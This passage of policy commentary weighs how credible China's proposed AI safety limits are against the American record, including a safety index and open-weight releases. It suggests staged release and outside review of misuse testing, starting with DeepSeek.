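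The American record makes this less damaging. xAI failed the same index, and the Hugging Face break-in began with an OpenAI model that the company had not released. The United States also opposes international limits on AI, so it is badly placed to criticize China's proposed limits as too weak. Kenya or Indonesia might reasonably welcome a useful rule from a country that does not fully comply with it.

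Japanese and European governments would probably be harder to persuade. They already doubt China's intentions, and they can compare DeepSeek with Anthropic or OpenAI, which disclose more and do better in the index. Strict limits on open weights would also restrict the product that developing countries most want from China, a tradeoff that most of its AI diplomacy has avoided.

The most credible proposal would build on what Chinese companies have already done. China could ask all developers to test their most capable models for severe misuse, show the results to outside experts and release the weights in stages. Z.ai could meet most of these conditions now. DeepSeek would have to change a lot, and since the state owns part of it, Beijing could start with DeepSeek.
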